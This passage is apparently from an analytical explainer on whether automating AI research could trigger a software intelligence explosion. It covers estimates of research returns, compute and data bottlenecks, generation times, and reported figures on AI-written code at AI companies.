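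Ord derives the same equation but uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values don't match. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Ord also questions whether the equation should use a power of *A*. If the rate of improvement were proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, progress would eventually outpace every exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. With any power above 1, progress does reach infinity in a finite time, so some of the dramatic behaviour in these models comes from a form that economists chose for convenience.

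### How much the threshold matters

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2 to the power β − λ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month and λ is 0.6:

| β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months | 11 months |
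| 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 16.7 months | 64 months |

Over a finite range, crossing the threshold matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. In the first row, which is technically an explosion, software efficiency would reach infinity after about 15 months if nothing stopped it. The last row is technically a fizzle, but a company in that row would still make its software a thousand times more efficient in under a year and a half, which would seem explosive to outsiders.

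Whether improvements make further improvements easier or harder matters more the further software can improve. The slowest case takes about twice as long as the fastest to reach a thousandfold gain, but almost six times as long to reach a millionfold gain.

The starting pace can matter more than *r*. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, even the accelerating company would need almost four years for a thousandfold gain. Conversely, Eth and Davidson calculate that with a first doubling of three days and an *r* of 0.9, the first year would contain roughly five years of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second roughly a year and a half.

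### Estimating *r* from past progress

Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates AI research, because the same equation should apply to research done by humans. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, *r* is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every ten, *r* is 1.25.

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of how quickly software efficiency has doubled:

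| Software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 9 to 16 months |
| Language translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Game playing, training | 4 months for Go, 25 days for Dota |
| Language models, training | 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14) |
| Language models, running | 3.6 months |
| Algorithms of all kinds, on very large problems | No real improvement for about half; 1 to 3 years for a quarter; under a year for a quarter |

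They gave the most weight to language models and settled on about six months. The eight-month figure is probably too high because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning. The 3.6-month figure is probably too low because it measures falling prices, which also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put *r* above 1. The data don't support a much firmer conclusion. If effort doubled every ten months, the uncertainty about efficiency growth in language models alone would allow any value of *r* from 0.7 to 2.

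The equation also depends on how much compute a model needs to run, since that determines how many AI researchers fit on a set of chips, but most of the estimates concern the compute needed to train one. Eth and Davidson expect the two to fall at similar rates, but they describe an exception. If researchers get the same performance from a model half the size, the compute needed to run it halves, while the compute needed to train it falls to a quarter because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress came from shrinking models, estimates based on training would double *r*, so a true value of 0.6 would appear as 1.2. Some other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model, which biases the estimates in the other direction.

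### From *r* to years of progress

Forethought's estimates of a 60% chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance of squeezing in more than ten, come from a simulation based on this equation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes how it works. The simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, holds compute fixed, and draws its main inputs at random from wide ranges:

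- **Initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Forethought based this partly on a survey of just five researchers.
- **Returns to research effort.** The value of *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1. This range includes adjustments for limited experiment compute and for AI becoming smarter as well as cheaper.
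- **Distance to the ceiling.** Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reaches fundamental limits. As it improves, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The median case reaches three years of progress even if software progress doesn't accelerate after the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software accounted for half of recent AI progress and compute for the other half. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays there, AI as a whole advances four years in one. The 60% figure therefore depends mostly on how much automation helps at the start, and on progress not slowing down too quickly afterwards.

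The 20% figure depends much more on the feedback loop. Ten years of progress in one would require *r* to stay favourable for a long time and the ceiling to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. Forethought calls this plausible but unlikely, and doesn't expect 30 years in one without a completely new approach to AI. The simulation also leaves out pauses for people to check a model's safety, assess legal risks or understand what the AI has done. Forethought writes that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". It is least sure about the ceiling, which it estimated partly by guessing how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain.

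### Problems with the data

Chan and colleagues calculate the tenfold speed-up using newer estimates of *r*, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill explained why they trust the estimates less than this use might suggest.

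Their first problem was measuring research effort. They counted published papers in each area, but ideas move between areas. For example, the design behind modern language models relies on "residual connections", which draw heavily on computer vision research. Counting only AI companies' staff and compute has the same problem, because companies also use academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*, unless academic ideas rarely work at the scale of a frontier model.

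The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume that it grew steadily. That assumption may no longer hold since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The estimate of *r* changes noticeably when effort is measured differently. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff gets the rest, *r* is about 0.96. This estimate doesn't allow for a fixed stock of chips, which in the simplest calculation would cut every estimate to a third of its value.

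Even with perfect data, the equation might not apply to AI research. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an AI company could multiply its research workforce a thousandfold in a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

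The equation also includes the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Any number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. Ord calls the process in the model an "efficiency explosion" for this reason, and treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Eth and Davidson similarly think that gains in ability matter more than gains in efficiency. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives separate conditions for efficiency and capability, and finds that an explosion requires both. If that is right, an *r* above 1 for efficiency alone would not be enough.

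Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on the same historical data won't help much, and that experiments would. They propose three kinds:

- Retrain models with old and new algorithms and old and new data, to find out how much "software" progress is really better data. If most of it is, a software intelligence explosion becomes less likely.
- Give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measure how many useful improvements each group finds.
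- Test whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips matters less.

The last kind is expensive because a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run. Only a few companies could run such a test, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

All these estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the research. Whitfill later worked with Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists and researchers on whether the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

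1. **The return to research**, which is the *r* of the earlier models. They estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
2. **How much better AI increases research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence on this.
3. **How much better algorithms improve AI.** They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that merges many benchmarks. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

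Since they know the first and third numbers roughly, they can work out what the second would have to be. Each ECI point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. That means a doubling of efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, would have to double research effort to keep the next doubling on schedule.

They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

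Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the loop appears to be getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They also list an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that input roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But the 9% is probably too high. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because research also needs compute, speeding up engineering by a given factor increases research effort by less than that factor.

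Another of their methods avoids self-reports. It estimates the extra research effort from each ECI point by multiplying the improvement in the AI workforce, which older Epoch AI work puts at roughly 15–30%, by the share of the research budget spent on running that workforce. By this method, a company would reach the 15% threshold only if it spent at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but it has not given the starting share.

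These findings are consistent with an *r* above 1. The equation for full automation assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, but people still do much of the work today. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%. A company could therefore be well short of a self-sustaining loop now and cross the threshold quite suddenly when AI takes over the remaining tasks.

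AI progress could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For instance, low-level code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as fast, however many AI engineers work on it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models several research sectors that make one another more productive, and an economy in which higher output pays for more research. Together, these feedback loops can make growth explosive even if returns in software alone are too low to do so.

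### The case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) makes one of the more detailed sceptical cases. Naam is a science-fiction novelist known for early and accurate forecasts of cheap solar power, so he is not sceptical of technology in general. He uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues and calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

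A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak falls much further short than 9% against 15%, which is a factor of about 1.7. For Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to give a shortfall that large, those 16 ECI points would have to have increased research effort by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.6. That is believable if engineers greatly overestimate their own productivity. The two figures differ mostly because of a disagreement about how much AI helps researchers today.

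Naam also argues that impressive AI numbers hide sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources.

The first of these arguments relies on the shape of a curve, which depends on the choice of axes. Every tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points on the ECI. The index therefore rises steeply and then flattens when plotted against compute, which looks like diminishing returns, but it forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index for mathematical convenience, and on that scale capability rises as compute to the power of 6.5, which looks like steeply increasing returns. An ECI point has no natural size, so none of these curves can settle whether improvements make further improvements easier or harder. That depends on how much research a more capable model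 gets done, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the feedback loop is the same whichever scale they use.

The argument about resources doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because steady progress requires exponentially growing effort whenever ideas get harder to find, whether *r* is above or below 1. The useful evidence is how fast the effort has to grow. If efficiency triples every year, research effort has to grow about 2.5-fold a year when *r* is 1.2 and about fourfold when it is 0.8. An AI company could use its own payroll and computing bills to check which growth rate is closer.

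## Limits set by experiments and by time

The feedback equation includes the number of researchers, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. They can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a network's design will improve a model, so they have to train one with the change to find out. Training also takes time, and an improved AI researcher can't start work until its training run finishes.

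### How far researchers can replace experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. All three equal 1 today, so an *L* of 10 means ten times today's research labour. The weight α is how much compute matters relative to labour.

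The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above 0, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If ρ is below 0, the two are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a fixed supply of one caps output. If ρ is exactly 0, there is no cap, but adding researchers alone helps less than adding chips as well. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0 corresponds to a σ of 1.

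Suppose that ρ is −0.2, that compute and labour have equal weights, and that the stock of chips is fixed. The formula becomes:

$$Y = \left[0.5 + 0.5\,L^{-0.2}\right]^{-5}$$

As *L* grows, the term with *L* in it shrinks towards zero. Only 0.5 to the power −5 is left, which is 32. Unlimited AI researchers could therefore make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings:

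| Research labour, compared with today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 36 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The columns barely differ in the first row, so even a careful measurement of the effect of ten times the labour would be little help in estimating the ceiling. They differ a lot at 10,000 times the labour, which is roughly the increase from full automation if a company with 2,000 researchers could run the equivalent of 20 million. The tenfold speed-up in *Situational Awareness* falls between the last two columns.

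The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At a ρ of −0.2, it drops from 32 to under 8 if compute has two thirds of the weight, which is about its estimated share of OpenAI's research spending.

The column for −0.4 is based on economists' estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson sets out and answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

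### Why the ceiling might be higher

Factory data may be a poor guide to AI research. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

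Estimates of ρ also tend to rise with the period they cover. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them within a month, but over decades an economy reorganises around whatever is plentiful, and the estimates are close to 0. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their own work in weeks.

Forethought also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In that case, both inputs grow together and the elasticity stops mattering. The loop accelerates whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, just as it would if chips were no constraint.

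Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. However efficient its software is, a company can run only 100 tests a month if each uses 1% of its chips for the whole month. Chan and colleagues make the same point about the available data, arguing that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training in the same proportion, so they don't loosen the limit if experiments have to grow in step with frontier models.

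Some engineers' experience supports the sceptics. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models could have rejected one of the decade's most valuable ideas.

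Forethought gives two replies to the objection that algorithmic progress depends on near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

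The historical answer depends on the measured progress having come from new ideas. If much of it came from scaling up a few old ideas, progress could have continued with very few frontier tests.

Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because Davidson finds it implausible that the ceiling on research speed is less than ten times today's speed. With unlimited skilled labour, he argues, a company could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and remove waste from every part of its code. But nobody has measured the ceiling, so a sceptic can still accept a low one.

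### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per person. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. For a company that minimises its costs:

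$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant}$$

Here *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of a unit of compute. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

With this equation, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. When they measured compute instead by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, dividing research compute by the compute used for training, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but zero is within the estimate's margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

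Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if chips were a good substitute for people. But models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

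The choice between these readings changes what a software intelligence explosion would require. If efficiency gains don't provide more of the experiments that matter, the conditions with a fixed stock of chips are:

| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* multiplied by labour's share of research above 1, so *r* above 3 if that share is a third |
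| Below 1 | Each discovery makes the next one easier, so that even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement fairly implausible. The middle one is also hard to meet, since the highest central estimate of *r* in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) is only 1.9.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. The biggest gap is research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only about 10%, which would make research compute about nine times training compute rather than a third of it.

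A ratio that drifted over the decade would bias both estimates, but one that was wrong by the same factor every year would only change the constant. Fixing the ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the second estimate, of how researchers and frontier experiments combine, uses no data in which the number of experiments varied.

Other figures are rough too, because staff counts include people who don't do research and many of the wages come from job advertisements. The two specifications still disagreed in every check that Whitfill and Wu tried. In 2026, Cunningham and coauthors, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

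The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose would be a better test, but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper one, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers expect little from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, researchers and compute are strong complements.

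### Training compute and data

Even if experiments needed no chips, a company would still need them for the final training run. This could be a separate limit, because some software improvements work only at large scale.

Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay starts from a puzzle about how fast software improves. Ho's best guess is the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, so at tenfold a year the newer software should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

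Scale may be part of the explanation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the type it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, close to the 2024 frontier in their data, gives an efficiency gain of over 20,000 times, nearly all of it from adopting the transformer and correcting the balance between a model's size and its training data.

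On this account, much of the apparent progress came from increasingly large training runs, which made better use of two old ideas. That progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers a company had.

The evidence is thin because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusion extrapolates their results by five orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that developers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they were planning them. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would look for different ideas and might find them.

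The other part of the explanation is better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that improvements in training data "utterly dwarfed" the effect of most changes to models and training algorithms. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, add examples written by other models, and pay specialist companies for material aimed at particular skills.

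A model can also learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. These gains can make software progress look faster than it is, because the calculation usually leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. They also do little to improve the most capable models, since someone has to train a better teacher first.

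*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments that compared better data with better model designs. Its authors warn that their data improvements might matter less for larger models. They trained small models, which have little spare capacity, so poor text harms them more than it harms a large model, which can absorb plenty of it and still learn the useful material.

If data explains most past progress, an intelligence explosion could be either harder or easier. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But reinforcement learning uses environments (collections of automatically scored tasks) instead of internet text. Epoch AI considers it a serious possibility that AI researchers could build better environments without any new chips.

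A reader commenting on the Epoch AI essay was less hopeful, arguing that by the time AI can do all AI research, companies will already have spent tens of billions of dollars on environments for every kind of office work, so the easy gains will be gone.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data would slow an explosion but not stop it. Software progress means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, so the self-improvement loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. This follows from the definition of software progress, but if better data produced most of the past gains, the source of future gains is still unexplained.

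An AI system can quickly test whether a change to a training algorithm helps, but in biology it might have to wait for laboratory results. Research could therefore accelerate a lot in software and mathematics and much less elsewhere.

Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, and gave about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Forethought, which usually takes the other side of this debate, had given 10–40% for almost the same event. Five orders of magnitude is five years of progress at Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, or more than ten years at the older estimate of threefold. Both sides therefore think that compute will probably, but not certainly, prevent something this extreme.

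### The time each round takes

In practice, AI improves in rounds. A company designs a model, trains it, tests it and puts it to work before the model contributes to its successor. In the equation for software progress, however, improvement is continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped with the next one.

Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes the noise well because the steps are too short to notice, but it can be badly misleading when each step lasts months.

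The generation time is how long one round takes, from an AI system to its improved successor. Ord writes the length of the *n*th round as *T*ₙ and the system's ability after it as *A*ₙ, and asks when ability would reach infinity in a finite time. A graph of such growth has a vertical asymptote, a date that the curve approaches while rising without limit. Mathematicians call this singular growth. It happens exactly when two conditions hold:

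- **The rounds fit into a finite time.** The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … has a finite total.
- **Ability has no ceiling.** Over enough rounds, *A*ₙ passes every level.

If only finitely many rounds of self-improvement happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability, then ability on that date is finite. If infinitely many rounds happen before that date and ability has no ceiling, it passes every level before then.

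The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the times approach zero, but their total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 100 years.

Bigger gains per round can't make up for rounds that are too long. If the rounds together took infinite time, ability would never reach infinity, even if every round multiplied it by an astronomical and growing number. If they together took a finite time, ability would reach infinity within that time, even if the *n*th round added only 1/*n*.

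Ord illustrates the role of generation time with an example that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed every couple of years. If AI took over designing them, each doubling would make the AI designers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years. Computers would therefore become infinitely fast after four years.

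Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years as before, but every later one also takes 0.25 years. The process settles at four doublings a year:

| Time since the start | Every doubling takes 2 years | Times halve without limit | Times halve to a floor of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
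| 3.5 years | 2 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | 32 times | – | About 540 million times |

With the floor, growth no longer becomes infinite, but it still reaches sixteenfold a year, which would transform the world. The last two columns are identical for the first three and a half years, so the early years are a poor guide to what comes later.

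Even if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential, provided each round brings a larger gain than the last. If successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls towards zero while every round still takes three months. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity.

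Ord considers a minimum generation time particularly likely and expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at human speed, then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations reach their minimum length, progress settles into a much faster exponential, which flattens as ability nears some upper limit. Ord doesn't find this reassuring, because a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

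### What sets the floor

The largest training runs are the most obvious candidate for such a floor. According to Chan and colleagues, they can take three months or more, about as long as the floor in the example above.

A company can shorten a training run by making training more efficient, but it can use each gain only once. If its software becomes four times as efficient on the same chips, it can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time or a better model in the same time. If it splits every such gain equally between shorter runs and better models, successive runs take 12 weeks, six weeks, three weeks and so on, for a total of less than 24 weeks. Each model then improves on the last by much less than it would with full-length runs. The rest of the work in each round, such as preparing the experiments, testing the model for safety and finding out why a run failed, would have to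 shrink at the same rate.

Another way around the limit is to keep the same pretrained model and improve it repeatedly with more reinforcement learning or a better harness. These rounds can take days or even seconds. But a harness that keeps rewriting itself around an unchanged model will probably run out of improvements quickly, as Ord argues, because the harness accounts for only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Chan and colleagues think both routes could help but say nobody knows how far either can go.

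Some research has to happen in sequence, which also limits how fast progress can go, and the feedback equation ignores this. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current state of the software limits how much extra research effort can achieve at once. This equation is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

### Signs that the limits are binding or loosening

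| Limit | Signs that it binds | Signs that it is loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | AI labour grows a hundredfold and progress speeds up only three or four times | Progress speeds up ten times or more with the same chips |
| Size of experiments | Ideas that work on small models often fail on frontier models | Smaller and smaller tests predict frontier results |
| Training compute | Software gains slow down when training runs stop growing | New models keep improving at the same training compute |
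| Data | Gains stay confined to tasks with automatic scoring | Gains spread to tasks that are hard to score |
| Time | Generation times level off at weeks or months | Generation times keep falling and each round still brings a similar gain |

In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. This is limited evidence against the idea that software progress depends on ever larger training runs.

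Companies' budgets could offer a test of the first limit. AI labour is getting cheaper very quickly. If it substitutes easily for experiments, companies should spend a growing share of their research budgets on labour, counting people and AI together. If the two are complements, that share should fall as cheap AI researchers produce more ideas and compete for chips to test them. An outsider would need to know how much a company spends on staff, on running AI researchers and on experiments. Growth in AI's share of the budget wouldn't be enough evidence of substitution for experiments, because AI could be replacing human staff instead.

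Generation times should be easier to report, and Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to disclose them for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company that works on three models at once can release one every month even if each takes three months to train, and it can finish a model long before releasing it.

Measurements over a limited period can't prove that growth will reach a singularity, since the next round might hit a minimum length. They could still help estimate speed. If rounds level off at three months and each doubles software efficiency, efficiency will grow sixteenfold a year, only modestly faster than the tenfold that Ho thinks is already happening.

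## How much AI research AI already does

The first claim in the chain concerns how much AI research AI does, and companies have published more figures about it than about any of the other claims. Most of the figures cover things that are easier to count than research, such as lines of code or hours of agent activity. Almost all of the figures come from company disclosures that *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on Georgetown's 2025 workshop, calls "patchy, voluntary releases."

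### Code written by AI

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic published both figures and called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

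The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much work it saves. If an engineer spends an hour explaining a task to Claude and checking the result, but could have written the code by hand just as quickly, AI has written 100% of the code and saved no time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even a 90% share would probably not double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

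Claude's share of code also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. People who now rarely write code by hand can't be producing that much. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its records miss some of Claude's code and that other software generates part of the rest. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80%, which leaves it little room to rise whatever happens to research.

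Counting the amount of code has a different problem. When code takes less effort to produce, people use it for less important work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the company evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

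### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in mid-2026 to work out what eight times the code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done. Kwa's simplest model is:

$$Y = c^{s}\, o^{1-s}$$

*Y* is a researcher's output, *c* is the amount of code they produce, and *o* is the amount of everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The exponent *s* is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If *c* grows eightfold and *o* stays the same, output is multiplied by 8 to the power *s*. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time, so output would be about 2.8 times as large (the square root of 8).

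This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
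| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is useless without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets easier. They would then need an enormous speed-up per hour to produce eight times the code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

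The assumption about how much time researchers used to spend coding matters much more. If coding took a third of their day, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it took a quarter, 1.7. Kwa chose one half because most people asked found it reasonable. Anthropic could replace this guess with a real figure if it knows how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

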